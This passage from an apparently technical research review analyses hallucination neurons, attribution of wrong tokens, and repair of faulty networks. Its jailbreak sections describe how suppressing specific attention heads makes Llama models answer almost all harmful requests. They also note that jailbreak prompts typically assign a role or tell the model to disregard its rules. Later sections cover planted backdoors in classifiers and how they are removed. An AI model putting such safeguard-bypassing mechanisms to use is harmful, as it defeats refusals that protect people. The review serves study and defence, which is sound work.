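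All three datasets contain factual questions with short answers. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, went further afield. They used 1,000 questions from each of six domains and five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and tested every classifier on every domain. The average AUC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. The gap appeared in all five models, from 0.160 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.294 in Phi-3.5-mini. These are the averages over the models, with the training domain on the left:

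| | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Legal | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Financial | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Science | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Moral | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Code | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

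Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons. Transfer between domains clearly fails, but the kind of knowledge may not be the reason, because the domains also differ in task. The general questions come from TriviaQA and have free-form answers. The financial task is to label a phrase's sentiment in one of three ways, so a wrong answer, such as labelling a neutral phrase "positive", is a misclassification more than an invented fact. The moral and code tasks are binary judgements.

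The same explanation may apply to the best transfer, which was between law and science. In Mistral 7B it reached 0.87 in one direction and 0.85 in the other, nearly as high as within each domain. The authors suggest that this is because both fields require structured reasoning. Law and science are also the only two domains with multiple-choice questions, so the classifiers may have learned to recognize an uncertain choice among listed options.

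Some classifiers did worse than guessing when applied to another domain. Nemotron 4B's code classifier had an AUC of 0.21 on moral questions, which Vaddi and Vaddi read as a sign that neurons tied to errors in one domain are tied to correct answers in another. A simpler possible explanation is that the model says "yes" too often about code and "no" too often about morals. A neuron that is more active when the model says "yes" would then predict errors on code and correct answers on moral questions, even if it had nothing to do with hallucination. The test also used only 66 moral questions, and the code classifier was barely better than guessing on code itself.

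The study also changed the measure of contribution, multiplying each activation by the length of the outgoing weights without dividing by the layer's output. It inferred that domains involve different neurons from the failure to transfer between them, rather than by counting the neurons that two domains share. Such a count would need care, because refitting the classifier for a single domain with different random seeds produced selections whose average agreement was only 0.467, similar to that in the Gemma resamples.

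The same instability affects their finding about chain-of-thought prompts, which ask the model to reason step by step. These prompts slightly raised the average AUC within a domain, from 0.783 to 0.806, and changed which neurons the fit selected. In Nemotron 4B, for instance, the number selected for general questions fell from 131 to 55. The authors say that reasoning reorganizes the signal across different neurons, but changing only the seed also replaces many of the selected neurons.

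The evidence so far suggests that a classifier trained on trivia is also useful for spotting wrong answers to other factual questions with short answers, though it probably needs a new cut-off. It is close to useless in most other tasks.

### Switching the neurons off and factual accuracy

If H-neurons cause false answers, switching them off should make a model more accurate. Both later studies tried this. Cavus and colleagues used 500 held-out questions and five random seeds:

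| Share of correct answers | Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | MedGemma 4B, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 49.6% | 48.6% |
| Selected neurons switched off | 47.2% | 47.7% |
| Selected neurons doubled | 49.0% | 46.7% |
| Random neurons from the same layers | 48.2% | 50.4% |

Switching the neurons off made both models slightly less accurate, whereas switching off neurons that cause errors should make a model more accurate. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the neurons have a causal effect, because the change was statistically significant and, in their view, random neurons did not reproduce it. But switching off random neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy by 1.4 points, compared with 2.4 for the selected neurons, and changed MedGemma's by 1.8 points, compared with 0.9. The significance test compared the selected neurons with the unmodified model, not with the random ones. Accuracy may also have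 dropped because a selection that includes negative weights can contain neurons that are more active during correct answers.

Vaddi and Vaddi scaled the neurons by factors from 0 to 3 in three models, on 200 questions per domain. Switching the neurons off raised the share of wrong answers by 0.19 percentage points, or about 7 answers in 3,600, and scaling them by 3 lowered it by 0.06 points. Neither change was significant. They conclude that H-neurons indicate hallucination but can't be used to control it, at least when so few are scaled.

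The null result does not contradict the original scaling experiment, which measured compliance instead of factual accuracy. The neurons may affect how readily a model goes along with a user but have little influence on whether its answers are correct. A cluster of similar neurons would also help explain the null result, because switching off one neuron leaves others active that can do the same job. A direct test would switch off a whole cluster at once. Cavus and colleagues propose something similar, a control group drawn from neurons that correlate with the selected ones, but have not done it yet.

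### Comparing groups of features

If the signal belongs to clusters, it may be better to compare clusters from the start. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this with sparse autoencoder features in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*. They ran Gemma 2 2B on a wide range of tasks, recorded how strongly each feature responded, and discarded features that were rarely active or responded to almost everything. They sorted the rest by response pattern into 270 groups, which they call parcels. Another language model named and described each parcel based on the texts that activated it most.

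To study a failure, they average a parcel's activation over the words of each answer and subtract:

Δ = mean over normal answers − mean over failed answers

A positive Δ means the parcel was more active when the model behaved correctly. The comparison covered hallucination, social bias, sycophancy and refusal failure, in which the model complies with a harmful request. Hallucination and bias mainly involved parcels for facts and social knowledge. Refusal failure and sycophancy showed larger differences in parcels that seem to regulate how the model responds. For example, a parcel named "Legal-Moral Evaluation" was much more active when Gemma 2 2B refused a harmful request than when it complied (Δ = 105.48).

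For hallucination, the result depended on the questions. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions, while those in NQ-Open are straightforward:

| Parcel | Δ on TruthfulQA | Δ on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|
| Country Identification | −39.28 | +39.66 |

The same parcel was more active during false answers on one dataset and during correct answers on the other. Sun and colleagues attribute this to two kinds of hallucination. They propose that on TruthfulQA the model retrieves a familiar association without checking it, which is consistent with a fact-checking parcel being more active in truthful answers (Δ = 47.82). On NQ-Open, they propose that the parcels that retrieve facts fail to work together. But the reversal could also come from the subject matter. If Gemma 2 2B answers questions about countries more accurately than other questions in NQ-Open, a parcel for countries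 will be more active in its correct answers there, much as one feature in GPT-2 small tracked the word "keys".

Either way, the reversal shows how a detector trained on one dataset can do worse than guessing on another. If a detector learned from TruthfulQA to associate this parcel with false answers, that association would be wrong on NQ-Open. Sun and colleagues trained and tested their detectors separately on each dataset, so this problem did not arise. The average AUC over six hallucination datasets was 0.681 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.840 for the larger Gemma 2 9B. For refusal failure, the AUC was about 0.99 for both models.

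They also changed the parcels' activity as the models wrote, strengthening up to three that were more active in normal answers and weakening up to three that were more active in failed ones. Factual accuracy improved on three datasets in both Gemma models. Refusals of harmful requests in one collection rose from 38.3% to 98.6% in the smaller model, although a model that refused everything would score 100% on that test. These effects are much larger than any from scaling H-neurons, but the intervention is also much larger, because each parcel contains many features, often in several layers. The paper describes no comparison with random parcels for these tests.

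### Whether groups are more stable than single neurons

Groups should be more stable than single neurons because, if near-duplicates fall into one group, it doesn't matter which of them happens to respond slightly more. In the example with neurons A and B, the pair's average gap is 0.99 in both samples, even though the L1 fit selects a different neuron each time.

Sun and colleagues give some evidence that their parcels are not just an artefact of one model. When they matched parcels between Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B by description, the activity of matched parcels corresponded more closely across models than that of random pairs. Single neurons cannot be compared this way between unrelated models, because neuron 4146 in one, for example, has no counterpart in another. The descriptions were also better than a version built from neurons at predicting which parcels would be active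 on 40 held-out datasets.

That concerns the map of parcels, though, not the selection of parcels for a particular failure. The detector selects parcels separately in each of five splits of the data, so the researchers could measure how well the selections agree, as Cavus and colleagues did for neurons, but the main paper does not report this. The parcel boundaries are also partly a matter of choice. The researchers chose 270 parcels using a score that combines the quality of the clustering with a language model's ratings of the descriptions, and a different number would have split or merged some parcels.

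Grouping also makes failures harder to locate. A parcel can span several layers, so naming one shows only roughly where a failure arises. An average can also hide members that respond in opposite ways. The Country Identification results show that a group's relation to failure can reverse from one dataset to the next even when its members stay the same.

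## Tracing wrong answers and failed refusals in language models

The studies of H-neurons looked for neurons that many false answers have in common. Contrastive attribution starts from one wrong answer instead. It takes the first wrong word that the model wrote and a right word that it could have written in the same place. It then calculates how much each input word, and each internal state of the model, contributed to the difference between them:

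difference = logit of the wrong word − logit of the right word

Suppose a user asks for a text without commas. The model has written "In the land of thy golden halls", and its two leading candidates for what comes next are a comma and "and". The contributions in this table are invented:

| Input word | Contribution to the comma | Contribution to "and" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| golden | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
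| halls | 4.5 | 2.0 | +2.5 |
| commas (in the instruction) | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Logit | 8.0 | 6.0 | +2.0 |

The comma's logit is 2.0 higher than that of "and", which makes the comma about 7.4 times as likely, and the model writes it. The word "golden" raised both logits equally, so it had no effect on the choice, though it would seem important if we looked only at the comma's logit. The word "commas" favoured "and", but only by 0.5. If it had favoured "and" by 3.0, the difference would have been −0.5 and the model would have followed the instruction. In terms of the attribution, the model failed by giving too little weight to one word of the instruction.

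Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, tried this on failures from four standard benchmarks. They used AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for language models, which in practice comes down to a multiplication:

relevance ≈ activation × modified gradient of the difference

Relevance is positive when it favours the wrong word and negative when it favours the right one. One backward pass through the model gives the relevance of every input word and internal state. Further passes show how relevance flows from the states of one layer to those of the next, and the researchers draw the strongest flows as an attribution graph.

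### Finding a single wrong word

| Benchmark | Task | Model that failed | Failures | Share suitable for analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | Qwen3-0.6B | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Long tasks with software tools | Qwen3-4B | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematics | Qwen3-0.6B | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | Qwen3-0.6B | 270 | 19.6% |

Four other language models each picked a token as the point where the answer first went wrong, and people checked the cases where at least two models agreed. On the three benchmarks with published figures, at least two models picked exactly the same token in 56% to 74% of cases, and picked tokens within three places of each other in 87% to 89%.

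The researchers kept a failure only if substituting the right word corrected the answer and the logit difference was greater than 1. They excluded most failures, 67.3% on IFEval and 68% on GAIA2, because they could not find a suitable right word. These shares are approximate because the paper's case counts vary from table to table. Because of this selection, the results apply to failures that one different word could have prevented. They provide little evidence about answers that go wrong gradually or problems that the model could not have solved anyway.

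The attribution doesn't seem to depend heavily on the choice of right word. In 12 cases, the researchers repeated it with three other pairs of words, and on average 7.5 of the ten input words that contributed most to the error stayed the same.

### How often attribution explained the failure

The relevance of the input words alone explained most of the failures analysed on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus. On MATH, a substantial share remained unexplained even with an attribution graph. For 23 of 57 suitable failures from IFEval, EvalPlus and MATH, the input words alone gave no clue to the cause.

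The most common explanation on all four benchmarks was that the model gave too little weight to a relevant word. In the real case behind the commas example, Qwen3-0.6B gave "commas" no negative relevance, while the larger Qwen3-4B gave it clearly negative relevance. In other failures, particularly in code and the long tasks with tools, the model gave too much weight to an irrelevant word. One programming problem asked for the even digits between two numbers, which could come in either order. Qwen3-0.6B's code started at the first number, `a`, instead of the smaller one. The attribution traced this error largely to an "(a" that should not have mattered.

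An attribution graph helped locate an error by Qwen3-0.6B on a prompt that told it to repeat the request first and then suggest names in double angle brackets. The model repeated the request but then wrote "First" where the opening brackets should have been. The prompt's words about brackets favoured the right answer, but "First" still scored 5.25 higher. In the graph, support for the brackets rose from 6.72 to 14.0 at layer 16 and overtook support for "First", but later layers added more to "First" than to the brackets.

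Arithmetic errors were harder to trace. In one MATH problem, the model had written that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4, and it then ranked 0 above 1, the correct next digit. No input word is responsible for this kind of error, and Tan and colleagues think that explaining it may require tracing individual neurons through the calculation. In another problem, nearly all the relevance came from the marker that opens every text, and very little from the reasoning in the prompt.

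Two annotators looked at the results and judged whether each attribution "explained" the failure. At first they agreed on only 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark. After they discussed the definitions, their agreement on EvalPlus rose from 47.4% to 88.2%.

The masking test is more objective. For 60 failures, the researchers masked the input words ranked as favouring the error most, one after another, until the model no longer ranked the wrong word first. This worked every time and took 1.7 words on average, compared with 3.7 when plain gradients were used for the ranking. The highly ranked words evidently did support the error. However, the model only had to drop the wrong word, not choose the right one, and the researchers did not mask random words for comparison. Masking also cannot test the most common explanation, that the model ignored an input word. If a model ignored the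 word "commas", removing that word changes nothing, so a researcher would have to strengthen its influence and see whether the comma disappears.

The researchers also ran larger Qwen3 models on the IFEval failures. Most of the errors disappeared, and the relevance of the instruction words became clearly negative. Some shift in relevance was inevitable, because relevance divides up the logit difference, which had changed sign. The fact that part of the shift fell on the instruction is more informative, because the larger models could have got the answer right for some unrelated reason.

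For the 23 harder cases, Tan and colleagues looked for the layers where the sources of relevance changed most. These were mostly among the last six to eight of the model's 28 layers, and the researchers recommend intervening there. But the relevance at the position of the wrong word grew from an average of 0.66 at the input to 18.85 at the last layer, so the biggest changes would tend to appear late even if the error had started much earlier.

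### Recognizing harm and refusing

Contrastive attribution is harder to apply to a failed refusal, because a refusal and a harmful answer can begin with the same word, such as "I". *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) reports such cases, in which a measure based on the first word found almost no difference between the two replies. Much of the research on jailbreaks therefore compares activations over groups of prompts.

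A refusal can fail because the model does not register that a request is harmful, or because it registers the harm and answers anyway. To tell these apart, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared harmful and harmless requests, some refused and some accepted, in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They calculated the average activations for the two groups that the models handled correctly, then scored each mishandled request:

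score = similarity to refused harmful requests − similarity to accepted harmless requests

If the similarities are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is +0.2 and the request is closer to the refused harmful ones. The researchers measured this at the last token of the request, and again at the end of the whole input, after the fixed markers that follow a user's message. The two positions gave opposite results:

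| Mishandled request | Closer to, at the end of the request | Closer to, at the end of the input |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful requests | Accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

At the end of the request, the activations mainly reflected whether it was harmful. A few tokens later, they mainly reflected whether the model was going to refuse. (In Llama 2, the second pattern appeared only in the later layers.)

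Zhao and colleagues also changed the activations directly. They took harmless requests, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, and added a question about whether the request could cause harm. Normally the model should say no. It tended to say yes when they shifted the activations in the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, but it still said no when they shifted them in the direction associated with refusal. Certain jailbreak methods weakened the refusal signal without removing the signal for harm, so in those cases the model had detected the harm before the refusal failed.

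### Attention heads under jailbreak prompts

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, looked for the parts involved, using three sets of prompts:

- harmless requests
- harmful requests that the model refused
- jailbreak versions of those same harmful requests, which the model answered

Successful jailbreaks were rare. Of about 10,000 attempts, only 378 pairs met the conditions for Llama-2-7B and 176 for Llama-3-8B.

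The researchers first found a direction in a middle layer that separates harmful from harmless requests and is associated with refusal. They then used the model's weights to calculate how much each attention head in that layer and the earlier ones contributes to it. For every head, they measured how far its contributions on two sets of prompts overlap, from 0 (completely separate) to 1 (identical). They kept the heads with an overlap below 0.5 between harmless and refused harmful requests, and sorted them by how they responded to the jailbreak versions:

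| Response to the jailbreak version | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B | Usual position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little change | 80 heads | 43 heads | not reported |
| Suppressed | 21 heads | 20 heads | early layers |
| Strengthened | 17 heads | 19 heads | middle layers |

The size of these groups depends heavily on the cut-off. Llama-3-8B has 7 suppressed heads at a cut-off of 0.4 and 45 at 0.6.

The researchers tested the suppressed heads by weakening their contribution to refusal while the model processed harmful requests without jailbreak wording. Llama-3-8B then answered 99.5% of the requests, up from about 0%, and Llama-2-7B answered 83.7%. When the researchers weakened the same number of random heads instead, the models answered only 4.0% and 10.2%, respectively. A smaller test on Llama-3-70B produced a similar result, although it took about 40 heads to reach the level that Llama-3-8B reached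 with eight.

These effects are much stronger than those in Perturbation Probing, where ablating refusal neurons in Qwen3-4B mostly changed the wording of the refusal. The experiments used different models and weakened different kinds of components in different ways, so the results do not contradict each other, but they show that a result about refusal in one model may not hold in another.

Random heads are also a weak control, since most of them probably have little to do with refusal. Weakening heads that respond to harm but that jailbreaks do not affect would be more informative. If that also made the model comply, the heads that jailbreaks suppress would be only one of several places where a refusal can break down. Another useful test would be to restore the suppressed heads to their normal activations during a successful jailbreak and see whether the refusal returns. Yin and colleagues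 claim only that suppressing these heads is enough to prevent a refusal, and accept that real jailbreaks may also work in other ways.

### The location of the failure

If the middle layers still register a harmful request that the model goes on to answer, the failure lies between recognition and refusal, but not necessarily between two particular layers. In a simple chain from recognition to refusal, the suppressed heads would come after the middle-layer heads that stay active, but most of them come before.

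Each attention head in a language model adds its output to a running total that all later layers can read, so an early head can contribute to refusal without acting through the heads in the middle layers. A jailbreak can then cut off the early head's contribution while later heads remain active. "Between recognition and refusal" describes a missing contribution, which a search for the first abnormal layer would not identify as missing.

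However, the middle layers' heads also responded less strongly to successful jailbreaks than to the original harmful requests. The average size of their responses was 44% lower in Llama-2-7B and 28% lower in Llama-3-8B. Ablating the strengthened heads reduced the remaining activity by a further 18% and 14%, respectively, so these heads account for some of it, but most comes from elsewhere.

It is also doubtful that the strengthened heads respond to harm. Yin and colleagues split each head's response between the original request and the words the jailbreak added. Suppressed and strengthened heads responded similarly to the original request, with medians close to zero. The added words lowered the suppressed heads' response by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised the strengthened heads' response by about the same amount.

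The researchers conclude that the strengthened heads sustain an internal signal of harm. But if these heads respond mainly to the jailbreak's wording, they might respond just as strongly when it surrounds a request for a cake recipe. The selection also favours such heads, since a head counts as strengthened only if the jailbreak version activates it more than the plain harmful request does. The heads that hardly changed are better evidence that the model still detects the harm, because they already separated harmful from harmless requests and kept responding similarly when the jailbreak succeeded.

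### Detecting harmful requests from the heads

Yin and colleagues built a detector that averages the strongest responses among the heads that separate harmful from harmless requests. It needs no trained classifier, but someone still has to choose its cut-offs. They tested it on ten collections of prompts and scored it by F1, which combines the share of flagged prompts that were harmful with the share of harmful prompts that it flagged, and has a maximum of 1.

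| Model | Refusals by the model itself | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.470 | 0.853 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.506 | 0.860 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.664 | 0.752 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.797 | 0.888 |

On Llama-3-8B, the detector did slightly better than WildGuard (0.880), a separate model trained to recognize harmful prompts. The activations contain information that does not affect whether the models refuse.

Some of that information may concern wording. On a collection of harmless prompts that safety systems often refuse by mistake, the detector for Llama-3-8B let through only 41.8% and flagged the rest as harmful. The model itself did worse, letting through 32.9%.

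### Layers where jailbreak and harmless prompts separate

In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) compared jailbreak prompts with harmless ones in every layer of eight models: three base models, three instruction-trained models, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its ability to refuse removed, and Mamba, which processes text without attention.

The researchers examined two kinds of representation, the output of each whole layer and the output of its attention heads. (For Mamba they used the component that plays a similar role.) For each layer, they arranged the activations in a three-way table, with one dimension for prompts, one for word positions and one for the entries in the list of activations at each position. They then approximated the table as a sum of 20 patterns:

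activation ≈ Σ (prompt value × position value × entry value)

A pattern with a prompt value of 2 for one prompt and 0.1 for another is 20 times as strong in the first. Each prompt has 20 such values per layer, and a simple classifier used them to label the prompt as a jailbreak or harmless.

The classifiers did well in all eight models and with both kinds of representation. The two kinds of prompt became separable in early layers, and in Mamba the separation grew with depth. Attention patterns differed in specific places, while the average size of the activations was broadly similar for both kinds of prompt.

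This separation also appears in base models, which nobody had trained to refuse, so it cannot be the failed refusal itself. It could reflect harmful content, but it could also reflect style, because most of the jailbreak prompts assigned the model a role or told it to disregard its rules. A classifier could learn to recognize such instructions without detecting harm. Wang and colleagues' probes had learned phrasing in this way, and their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on data from new sources. Kadali and Papalexakis caution that a layer where the prompts separate does not necessarily cause the jailbreak.

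They did intervene on the layers, using the version of Llama that could no longer refuse. For each prompt, they skipped the layers whose activations looked most like those of a jailbreak. Of 100 jailbreak prompts, 78 did not lead to a harmful answer, and 94 of 100 harmless prompts still received a proper answer. When they skipped only the attention outputs, these counts were 61 and 92.

The 78 include incoherent and truncated replies, which a damaged model would also produce. Harmless prompts largely avoided that damage because the method skips a layer only if the prompt looks like a jailbreak at that layer. The paper gives no figure for the same prompts without skipping, or with randomly chosen layers skipped. The result shows that skipping layers can disrupt answers to prompts that look like jailbreaks, but it is weak evidence that jailbreaks take effect in those layers.

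### Comparing refused requests with answered ones

Harmfulness, wording and the failure itself are hard to separate because most comparisons change more than one of them:

| Groups compared | Differences between them |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts and ordinary harmless prompts | Harmfulness, wording and sometimes a failed refusal |
| Refused harmful requests and successful jailbreak versions of them | Wording and a failed refusal |
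| Harmful and harmless requests in the same jailbreak wording, all answered | Harmfulness and a failed refusal |
| Harmful requests in the same jailbreak wording, some refused and some answered | Mainly a failed refusal |

Kadali and Papalexakis made the comparison in the first row, and Yin and colleagues made the one in the second. The comparison in the last row comes closest to isolating the failure, because both groups consist of harmful requests with the unusual wording. A head that responds to role-play instructions or to harm would be equally active in both. The groups may still differ in severity, since a model may refuse the more serious requests and answer the milder ones.

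Some researchers have compared refused and answered requests, as Sun and colleagues did with groups of features in NeuroCogMap. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) describes a probe trained on activations to distinguish successful jailbreaks from failed ones, which reached an AUC of 0.971 to 0.976 depending on the layer. The activations predict the outcome very well, but the score hardly varies between layers, so it doesn't show where the refusal fails, and the probe may have learned which styles of jailbreak tend to succeed.

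*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) used a similar probe in two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Phi-3.5-mini, but only on the last layer, where a difference may just reflect the reply the model is about to give. The paper calls the probe "directional evidence, not a causal test" and notes that a causal claim would require activation patching.

Even the right comparison needs correct labels. The work on first words also found, in a few examples, that an automatic grader tended to mark successful jailbreaks as harmless. If such errors put many answered requests in the refused group, the groups become more alike and the heads that distinguish them are harder to find.

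## Repairing the located part

Repair tests whether a comparison has found the part that causes a failure. If it has, changing that part should remove the failure, leave the network's other behavior intact, and work better than changing the same number of randomly chosen parts. Removing the failure is weak evidence by itself, because a network that answers "cat" to everything also no longer mistakes pandas for monkeys. Even a repair that meets all three conditions doesn't show that the fault lay only in the changed part, since the experiments on editing facts found that a change elsewhere can work as well.

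### Retraining on selected images

MODE, the debugging method of Ma and colleagues, locates neurons in the network but repairs the network by changing its training data rather than editing those neurons directly. Suppose a digit classifier often wrongly outputs "5".

1. MODE chooses a layer. It freezes the network up to the first layer, attaches a new output layer and trains only that. It then does the same for the second layer, the third and so on. When one more layer hardly changes the results, it picks the layer before. (If the network does well on training images of a digit but badly on new ones, the search runs backward from the output instead.)
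2. It makes two heat maps of the chosen layer, one for images correctly labelled 5 and one for images wrongly labelled 5. A neuron's value in a heat map is the weight of its connection to "5" in the new output layer, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. The paper does not explain exactly how each group of images gets its own weights.
3. It subtracts the first heat map from the second. Neurons with large positive differences matter mainly for the errors.
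4. It uses the differences to score new training images, and retrains the network on a mixture of selected and random ones.

Here is an invented example with three neurons:

| Neuron responds to | Importance for correct 5s | Importance for false 5s | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat bar at the top | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Closed loop at the bottom | 0.1 | 0.7 | +0.6 |
| Curve on the right | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

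An image's score is the sum of its activations multiplied by these differences. A neat 5 with activations of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 scores −0.39, and an untidy 5 with 0.4, 0.9 and 0.8 scores +0.34. The neat 5 is the better training example because it lacks the misleading loop. Ma and colleagues describe choosing images like the neat 5 in one passage, but in another they describe choosing images in which the faulty features are strong. Both could help, because training on a 5 without a loop teaches the network that a 5 doesn't need one, and training on a 6 with a loop teaches it that a loop isn't evidence for a 5.

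In the real case, five minutes of retraining on 2,000 images raised the classifier's accuracy on the digit 5 from 74% to 94% and its overall accuracy from 88% to 93%. The paper describes the fault as the network reading 6s as 5s, but the network must also have misread many 5s. The 74% is the share of 5s it recognized, and misreading 6s would not lower that share.

Ma and colleagues tested 29 models in six applications, including digits, clothing, faces and age groups. Their headline result is an average improvement in accuracy from 75% to 93% on simple tasks. This figure covers only the faulty label in the digit and clothing models, whose overall accuracy rose from 85% to 93%. For five models trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the faulty label rose from 75% to 91%.

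It is hard to tell how much of this gain came from localization. In three of the applications, the researchers also retrained the same models on the same number of random images. Across the six faults tested there, accuracy on the faulty label rose by an average of 19 points with MODE and 9 points with random images. So the selection helped, but perhaps only by supplying more images of the faulty label. In one case, the new training data for the digit 1 were 500 selected 1s and 1,500 random images, so about a third of the images were 1s instead of a tenth. A fairer control would have used 500 random 1s, or 500 images selected with a heat map of randomly chosen neurons. The researchers also used the test images to decide when to stop retraining, which probably made the final accuracies slightly too high.

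The best evidence that MODE locates faults correctly comes from a smaller experiment on four faults in five-layer networks. Heat maps of the layer MODE selected led to better repairs than heat maps of the other layers.

### Filters responsible for one error

In *Where do Models go Wrong?*, Levin, Shu and colleagues (2022) looked for the source of a single misclassification by comparing filters, the sets of shared weights that produce feature maps. They calculated the gradient of the loss for each weight. The loss measures how wrong the network's answer is, and a large gradient means that a slight change in the weight would make the answer much better or much worse. A filter's saliency is the average size of its weights' gradients.

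Some filters, especially in early layers, have large gradients on almost every image. The researchers therefore compared each filter with its own usual level on a validation set, a collection of images held back from training:

standardized saliency = (saliency on this image − average saliency) / standard deviation

If a filter has a saliency of 0.30 on the misclassified image, an average of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.05, its standardized saliency is 0.4. A filter with a saliency of only 0.05, an average of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.01 has a standardized saliency of 3, so it ranks far higher.

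They tested the ranking on all the validation images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Switching off the 100 most salient filters for an image lowered the network's confidence in the wrong class by up to 30%, compared with about 7% for 100 random filters. Switching off the least salient filters did not change that confidence. At best, switching off about 30 filters corrected the label for 12% of the images. Switching off more corrected fewer images, presumably because the network also needed some of those filters to recognize the right class.

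Levin and colleagues then adjusted the salient filters instead of removing them. For each misclassified image, they took one small training step on that image alone, changing only the salient filters. Changing 150 of them, about 0.6% of all filters, corrected as many of these images as changing the entire network. It also corrected other images with similar saliency profiles significantly more often than changing random filters did. Those other images came from a separate collection that the network had not seen in training.

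This is better evidence than the accuracy on the adjusted image, because a fault shared by several images should respond to one repair. But the researchers checked for side effects only on images the network already misclassified. Many of the similar images involved the same two classes, such as two breeds of large white dog, sometimes with the error reversed. A training step that makes the network more likely to output "great Pyrenees" would correct some of these errors but might create new ones on kuvasz photographs it had labeled correctly.

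### Backdoors as planted faults

Backdoors avoid some of these uncertainties. A researcher who plants one knows that the network has a defect and how it should behave instead. The researcher can also turn the failure on or off by adding the trigger to an input or removing it.

The simplest comparison is to run the same photograph through the network with and without the trigger. But if the trigger is a small square, some neurons will respond just because they detect squares. A researcher who has a clean copy of the network can run the triggered photograph through that too. Neurons that respond to the square in both networks are probably doing their normal job, while those that respond only in the faulty network may carry the backdoor.

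Backdoor success is the share of triggered inputs that still produce the planted output after a repair, and clean accuracy is the repaired network's accuracy on inputs without the trigger.

People who download a network from someone else usually have neither the trigger nor a clean copy, so some methods need only normal inputs. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) describes two of them. Fine-Pruning, from 2018, removes the neurons with the lowest average activation on normal inputs, on the assumption that the trigger may work through them, and retrains the rest. Adversarial Neuron Pruning, from 2021, disturbs the weights and removes the neurons most sensitive to the change.

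Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, tested Fine-Pruning on two classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. These are the percentages before and after:

| Network and type of backdoor | Backdoor success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, small patch | 100 → 0.7 | 91.9 → 91.3 |
| VGG-19, blended trigger | 100 → 0.2 | 91.5 → 83.6 |
| VGG-19, label-consistent | 95.6 → 0.1 | 91.3 → 72.6 |
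| ResNet-34, small patch | 100 → 0 | 94.1 → 92.1 |
| ResNet-34, blended trigger | 100 → 0.3 | 93.1 → 91.9 |
| ResNet-34, label-consistent | 98.7 → 18.9 | 93.1 → 92.0 |

Pruning removed the patch backdoor from VGG-19 with almost no loss of accuracy. Removing the label-consistent backdoor, in which the tampered training images keep their correct labels, lowered accuracy by nearly 19 points, so pruning must have damaged much more than the backdoor in that case.

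The same experiments show why a fall in backdoor success is weak evidence on its own. When the researchers mirrored each test image without changing VGG-19, the success of the patch backdoor fell from 100% to 1.1%, with a clean accuracy of 91.0%. The mirrored patch was in the wrong place to trigger the backdoor. A backdoor can depend so closely on the details of its trigger that many changes disable it, including some unrelated to where it is stored.

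### Changing the located weights

A more direct approach is to give the located weights new values. *Arachne* (2019) does this for ordinary misclassifications. According to *NeuRecover* (2022), *Arachne* scores each weight leading into the final layer by the gradient of the loss on misclassified inputs and by the weight multiplied by the output of the neuron that feeds it. *FairFLRep* scores weights in much the same way.

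Arachne then searches for new values with particle swarm optimization. It starts with many candidate sets of values and repeatedly moves each candidate towards both the best set that candidate has found and the best set any candidate has found. To protect existing behavior, it scores every candidate on inputs the network handles correctly as well as those it gets wrong.

Protecting correct answers matters because most networks are right far more often than they are wrong. Suppose a network labels 9,000 of 10,000 images correctly. A repair that corrects 10% of the errors fixes 100 labels, but if it also changes 2% of the correct labels to wrong ones, it adds 180 new errors. Reporting only the share of errors corrected would make this repair look like a success. NeuRecover uses the network's training history to try to limit such new errors.

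CARE, the method in *Causality-based Neural Network Repair* (2022), also adjusts weights with a particle swarm but chooses the neurons by their estimated causal effect on the failure. *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair* (2025) argues that repairs based on correlations rather than causes often fail to generalize. AI-Lancet (2021) compares internal features to locate the neurons behind a fault, then reverses the signs of their values without a search.

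*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* compares these methods with its own, SHARPEN, which locates neurons by comparing a faulty network with a clean one. SHARPEN also searches for new weights by trying many candidates, but it learns which weights should change together. The table gives backdoor success and clean accuracy in percent, calculated from the published changes:

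| | VGG13, patch | VGG13, warped images | VGG16, patch |
|---|---|---|---|
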